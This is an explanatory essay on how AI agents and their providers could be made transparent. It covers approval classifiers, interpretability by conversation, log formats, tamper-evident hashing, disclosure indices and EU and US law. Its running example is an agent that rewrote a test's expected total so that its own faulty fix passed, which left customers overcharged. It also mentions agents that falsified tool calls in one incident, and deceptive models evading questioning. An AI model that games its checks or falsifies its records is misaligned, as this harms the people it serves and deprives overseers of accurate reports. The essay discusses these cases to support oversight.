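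Some companies now have another model screen the agent's actions, so that users get fewer approval requests and may consider each one more carefully. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption for the user. These figures don't show how often the classifier is right to step in. Willison considers a similar mode in Claude Code better than constantly asking the user for approval, but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

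An agent can also express uncertainty by stopping to ask the user a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Asking is more natural than giving a percentage, and it draws the user's attention to a particular decision. But it works only if the agent detects its own uncertainty. The web shop agent misread the documentation and recorded the wrong total as fact, so nothing prompted it to ask.

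### Learning about a model by talking to it

Most explanations are the same for every reader. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should instead teach the user about itself in conversation. It would keep track of what she knows and where she is confused, and offer explanations she hasn't thought to ask for. Over time, she would build her own understanding of how the model behaves. The paper compares the model to a teacher whose success depends on how well the student understands.

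In the web shop, the agent might notice that the programmer assumes it never changes tests, and tell her that it sometimes does when the documentation contradicts them. If that were true, she could use the information in every later job, whereas an explanation of one edit would help her only once.

A model that explains itself fluently may still be wrong about how it works. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds did not match what researchers found in its computation. Conversation could make such errors more convincing, because the model adapts its explanation to what the user finds easy to believe.

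Kim and colleagues accept part of this. They say their approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so methods that inspect the model's internals may be better for high-stakes uses. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its activations, and checking whether its account matches the changes. They argue that it would be hard for a deceptive model to avoid contradicting itself in a long conversation, even if researchers had no access to its internals.

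The combined method is promising, but only for people with access to the activations, which the programmer doesn't have. She could look for contradictions, though the experiment with Theta suggests she would often miss them. Doing so also wouldn't expose an honest mistake that involves no contradiction, such as Haiku's claim about addition.

Kim and colleagues describe hypothetical examples and report no experiment. They expect evaluation to be difficult because the user's replies shape the explanation, so each person receives a different one. They recommend measuring practical results, such as whether people debug a model faster. Researchers could also ask users after the conversation to predict what the agent will do in new situations, then compare those predictions with its behaviour. A persuasive but false explanation should lead to bad predictions.

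### Whether proven reliability is enough

If explanations do so little for users' judgement, perhaps users should rely on test results instead. People take medicines and board aircraft without knowing how they work. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust. It resembles trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses, whereas intrinsic trust comes from following the doctor's reasoning and finding it sound. Extrinsic trust can come from experts' opinions, records of a system in use or tests, and in each case the user is trusting the evaluation.

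For much routine work, this is a good argument. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, so users can usually undo a mistake once they notice it. Explanations also become less useful as agents improve. Suppose an agent gets 99 of 100 tasks right, and its explanations still lead users to reject 60% of wrong results and 10% of right ones. Users would reject about 16 good results for every error they caught, compared with 1.5 for an agent that got 90 right.

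The comparison with medicines has limits. A clinical trial tests a fixed substance at a set dose for a defined condition, whereas an agent receives different files, tools and instructions in every run, and its provider can replace the model at any time. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an evaluation justifies trust only if its cases resemble those the user will face and its measure reflects what she cares about. The web shop run, for example, was a success if judged only by its passing tests.

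Ruling out rare failures also takes many runs. If each run independently has a probability *p* of serious failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, this falls below 5% after about 300 runs. To show with 95% confidence that serious failures happen in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without one. Nobody is likely to do that for every new version of an agent and every kind of task.

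Passengers don't need to understand aircraft because engineers do and because investigators examine crashes, so aircraft are a poor example of reliability without explanation. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Users of AI agents can't yet rely on experts in this way, because developers can't fully explain their own models. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues argue that developers should build interpretability into agents from the start instead of treating it as an optional diagnosis afterwards. They offer no evidence that this would improve users' decisions, but interpretability would clearly be useful to developers and investigators.

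A user who supervises an agent is closer to a pilot than to a passenger, because she has to notice when the automation is failing. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. They could not have known from a good safety record that they needed to intervene at that moment.

The web shop's programmer needed such a signal. Without any insight into the model, the scaffold could have compared the files before and after the run and warned her that the agent had changed the test it was supposed to pass.

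## What an agent and its provider would have to disclose

A warning that the agent had changed its own test would have answered one of the programmer's questions. She has others before, during and after a run, and the provider and the shop could answer most of them with ordinary records, without explaining the model's internals.

| The user's question | What would answer it | Who checks it | What it cannot show |
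|---|---|---|---|
| Before: What may the agent do? | A list of permissions that the scaffold enforces | The shop's administrator | Whether a permitted action is a good idea |
| Before: On whose authority? | A separate account for the agent, linked to the person who started it | The administrator | Whether she understood what she was delegating |
| Before: With which data? | A list of the files and services it can read, and where their contents go | Whoever handles data protection | What the model learned in training |
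| Before: How reliable is it at this? | Test results for this version on similar tasks | An outside evaluator | Whether this run will succeed |
| During: What does it plan to do? | A plan that names the files it will change | The user | Why the model chose this plan |
| During: Is it about to do something irreversible? | A request for approval that states the exact effect | The user | Consequences outside the system |
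| During: Has it left the plan? | An automatic comparison of actions with the plan | The scaffold, then the user | Whether the departure is a mistake |
| After: What did it do? | A complete log | An investigator or auditor | Why the model chose each action |
| After: Where does this claim come from? | A link to a stored copy of the source | The user | Whether the model relied on that source |
| After: Can I undo or contest it? | Saved earlier versions, and a person with power to change the result | The shop and the provider | Harm that has already happened |

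*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Vector Institute in Toronto, also divides transparency into what people need before, during and after a run. It points out that users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected outsiders need different views of the same record. The web shop's customers are affected outsiders who need to know that the shop overcharged them and how to get their money back. A list of tool calls wouldn't help them.

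### Before the run

Permissions are probably the most useful item in the table, because the scaffold can enforce them. If the shop had made its tests read-only for the agent, the agent could not have rewritten one, whatever the model computed. A separate account for the agent also matters, because if it works under the programmer's account, the shop's records will list her as the author of the edit.

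Users can easily misjudge how much they are delegating. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. One of them, ChatGPT Agent, answers questions and acts on websites from the same chat window, so users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

Reliability figures are useful only if they cover the kind of task the agent will be given. Suppose a provider reports that its agent solved 180 of 200 programming tasks. Its true success rate on such tasks is probably between 85% and 94%. But if only ten of them were pricing bugs and the agent solved nine, its success rate on pricing bugs could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The provider would have to publish results by type of task, and an outsider would have to check that the tasks had not been in the training data.

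### During the run

A plan such as "fix the discount bug" is too vague to check the agent's actions against. If the plan names the pricing file as the only file to change, the scaffold can stop the agent when it tries to edit a test and ask the programmer what to do. Many departures from the plan will be sensible, since an agent often learns where a bug is only after it starts work, and stopping at every one would cause the same fatigue as constant approval requests.

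A request for approval should describe the effect of the action, as in "Change the expected total in the discount test from 61.20 to 72" rather than "Allow file edit?", so that the programmer has a chance to notice the problem. According to Staufer and colleagues, command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits, while browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Users of five of the 30 agents cannot easily intervene once a task has started. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that act autonomously have none documented. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once.

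### After the run

An agent that cites its sources can still mislead. The web shop agent could have linked its claim about the correct total to the documentation page, which does contain the number 72. The programmer would have had to read the surrounding text to see that the example was about an expired code.

The shop can undo the edit to the test in seconds if it keeps earlier versions of its files. But it still owes 10.80 euros to each customer who paid 72 euros instead of 61.20. To identify them, it needs the log to show when the agent declared the bug fixed, and its sales records to show who used a discount code.

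### One log entry, field by field

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for the records that software keeps of its activity. A span is a record of one operation, such as a call to a model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from OpenTelemetry, gives standard names to many of the fields. The invented entry below is for step 20 of the web shop run, when the model requested the edit to the test. Its last three fields are not part of the conventions.

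| Field | Value | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | chat | The scaffold called a model |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | example-ai | The provider that the scaffold was set up to use |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | coder-2 | The model it asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | coder-2-0914 | The version that answered |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | discount-17 | The run this step belongs to |
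| `gen_ai.request.temperature` | 1.0 | How random the choice of tokens was |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 41200 | How much text the model received |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | "Finish only when all tests pass." | The provider's standing instructions |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | "… Test expects an outdated total." | The context, including the misleading summary |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | Edit discount test: 61.20 to 72 | What the model asked for |
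| File change | Old and new versions of the test | What the scaffold actually did |
| Approval | None needed (rule 4, project files) | The permission that allowed the edit |
| Previous entry | 9f3c… | Whether anyone has altered the log since |

OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the real one, because some companies pass requests on to models hosted elsewhere. The name of the model version that answered helps to identify the real model, but OpenTelemetry's conventions only recommend recording it.

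The entry contains two possible reasons for the edit. The model's standing instructions were to finish only when all tests passed, and the summary described the test's total as outdated. An investigator cannot tell from the log which of these, if either, affected the edit. To find out, they would have to repeat the step many times without the first, then many times without the second.

She could do this only if somebody had kept the text. The conventions always require the operation and the provider, plus some other fields, such as the requested model, when they are available. The standing instructions and the input messages are opt-in, so a company can follow the conventions and still omit the two fields that would help her most. This is a serious gap because a failure is much easier to trace with the input to each step.

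The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels the agent fields "Development", and OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, advises readers to treat them as provisional.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

OpenTelemetry's format is mainly for engineers monitoring and debugging their software. Raza and colleagues propose a record that auditors can use, with a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for each decision. The packet contains a summary of the plan with the alternatives the agent rejected, references to the evidence it retrieved, its tool calls and their results, any guardrails it triggered, timestamped signatures, and an estimate of the energy it used.

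Software also uses the packet to check each result before the system releases it. The packet must be signed and match the log, the agent's actions must agree with its plan to at least a set degree τ, and any difference in how the agent treats groups of people must be no larger than a limit ε. If a check fails, the system flags the decision, notifies a person and rolls the result back.

The second check would have been useful in the web shop, but a threshold can miss a single important departure from the plan. Suppose agreement means the share of actions that were in the plan. If the agent took 20 actions and only the edit to the test was unplanned, agreement is 95%, and the run passes any threshold up to that level. A rule that always stops edits to tests would work better here.

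The list of rejected alternatives is the least reliable part of the packet, because the scaffold can usually record them only from the model's own text, which may not reflect how the model chose. An auditor should treat the list as unverified model output, even though it is in the same signed packet as the tool calls.

A packet could draw its tool calls and inputs from OpenTelemetry records. But the packet is still a proposal, and Raza and colleagues did not test it in a deployed system or with users.

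### Making a log tamper-evident

Auditors need to know whether anyone changed a log after the run. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry in the log then includes the hash of the entry before it:

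hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the content of entry *i* and H is the hash function. If someone later changes entry 20 to hide the edit to the test, h₂₀ changes, and so does every hash after it.

Anyone who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the hashes. To prevent this, the scaffold can send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals, or sign it with a key that neither the agent nor the shop can reach. A related method arranges the hashes in a tree. The owner of a log with a million entries can then prove that it contains a particular entry by supplying about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is about a million), without revealing the other entries.

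These methods protect an entry only after the scaffold writes it. They can't show that the entry was true, and agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified some tool calls as they made them. They also can't show that the scaffold recorded everything. Numbering the entries reveals a missing entry in the middle of a log, but not an action that was never logged.

Records held by other parties, such as websites, can help show what an agent did. ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent that signed its requests this way.

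### What companies disclose now

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents, using public sources up to 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety and its evaluation. They found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
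| No documented practice of telling people they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |

A company may have done testing that Staufer and colleagues found no information about, and some companies will have published more since. The researchers gave them four weeks to correct the record, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The researchers found information on all eight safety items for Anthropic's Claude Code, but on only one each for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus.

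The other main count covers the companies that make the models. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The fall from 58 to 41 is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them harder. But some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies that prepared a report for the index also fell, from 14 to seven. Some that declined said that their team was too busy or that this kind of transparency does not suit firms that sell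 to businesses.

A high score on this index would not necessarily help the web shop's programmer. Many of the indicators cover training data, energy and the company's organisation, and only a few cover what she would need to investigate a run, such as the default system prompt and the reasoning text.

### What companies usually withhold

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions, written in ordinary text, that a company places before the user's request. It can explain a lot about an agent's behavior. If the web shop agent's provider had told it to finish only when all tests pass, that instruction would be an obvious possible reason why it rewrote the test.

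Orchestration is how the scaffold divides up work, shortens the context and determines when to stop. Of the 30 agents in the index, 23 are fully closed. The other seven, including Codex, have a public framework or scaffold, but users can't see what happens on the provider's servers.

A provider that routes requests among several models would have to disclose which model answered each request, so that the customer could tell whether a reliability figure applied. It might send easy requests to a cheaper model but publish test results for the expensive one. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate office work, choose the model automatically.

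Companies often mention safety tests without publishing the results. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested the security of Breeze but gives no methods or findings. Staufer and colleagues compare this selective reporting to "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level principles but not the evidence needed to judge the risk.

Sometimes no single company has all the information about an agent. HubSpot builds its agents on OpenAI's models, and its customers then configure the agents for uses that HubSpot cannot always foresee. The customers cannot inspect the model. Someone who wanted the complete record of a failed run might have to ask OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer.

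### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its main record-keeping duties on high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications or assesses people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. When a deployer uses such a system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

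Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the end of 2027.

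The Act fits agents badly. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and a general-purpose agent has no single purpose. The web shop agent would not count as high-risk, so the Act would not entitle the programmer to any of these records. If a company used the same agent to sort job applications, Article 25 could make that company the legal provider and require it to document a model it cannot inspect.

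Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, so an agent's log could perhaps satisfy the article without including the full input to each step. Six months may also be too short a time to keep the logs of an agent with a memory, because an error it saved in January could affect a decision in September, after the log that explains it is gone. Raza and colleagues match the Act's articles to the parts of an agent and find a gap in how current regulation covers coordination between agents.

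EU data protection law already gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions. In one case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible approach for agents, although a company that uses a language model may not know which principles the model applied.

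American rules on audits are narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to developers of the largest models. These laws could help people investigate an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but they do little for someone whose agent overcharged her customers.

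Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using software that largely decides or substantially assists hiring unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor divides the rate at which the software selects people from each group by the rate for the most selected group. If those rates are 30% and 40%, the ratio is 0.75. The auditor can calculate this without explaining how the model works. But the result describes the system as it was during the audit, and an agent's provider may replace the model the following week.

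### What disclosure costs

A complete log contains everything the agent read, which in a web shop includes customers' names, addresses and orders. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires monitoring tools that capture prompts to let companies turn this off, and privacy is the first reason given. Companies also have to delete personal data when they no longer have grounds to keep it, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. They can resolve this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the log, so that they can later delete the text without breaking the chain of hashes. They should add a random string to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry, such as an email address, and check the guess against the hash.

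Disclosure can also help attackers. A published list of an agent's guardrails shows them what to avoid, and they could steal a log to get the passwords in it. These risks are a stronger reason not to publish some records than not to keep them or show them to an auditor. The same applies to trade secrets, since a competitor could copy a system prompt or train its own model on another model's reasoning text, but an auditor can read both under a duty of confidentiality.

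Volume is a more practical problem. Suppose each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the context. A log that stores the full input to every step will contain

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens,

although only 100,000 of them are new. The scaffold can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces each step received. OpenTelemetry had a related problem. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that an earlier format created a separate event for every message, and that long conversations produced so many events that engineers struggled to search them.

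Even a compact log is too long for most users, so the complete record is mainly for whoever investigates when something has gone wrong.

### Whether "black box" is an excuse

A company can use the term "black box" to avoid questions it could answer. Even if nobody can explain the model, the company's staff can read the system prompt, look up which model handled a request and publish their test results. The differences between companies support this criticism. IBM and xAI both build large neural networks, yet IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how highly each company prioritizes transparency.

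The reply to this criticism is that full disclosure would still leave the model unexplained. IBM publishes its model's parameters, for example, and the model is still a black box. Even with every prompt, log and test result from the web shop agent's provider, the programmer would not know why the model overlooked the word "expired".

Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different questions. Secrecy is the obstacle when the company's staff could look up the answer, and the black box is the obstacle when they would have to do research on the model and might fail. Sometimes an outsider cannot tell which applies. The agent may have relied on the documentation over the pricing rules because of something in its training that nobody understands, or because its system prompt contained an instruction to treat documentation as authoritative. Until the provider discloses the prompt, the programmer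 cannot find out whether answering her question would take research.
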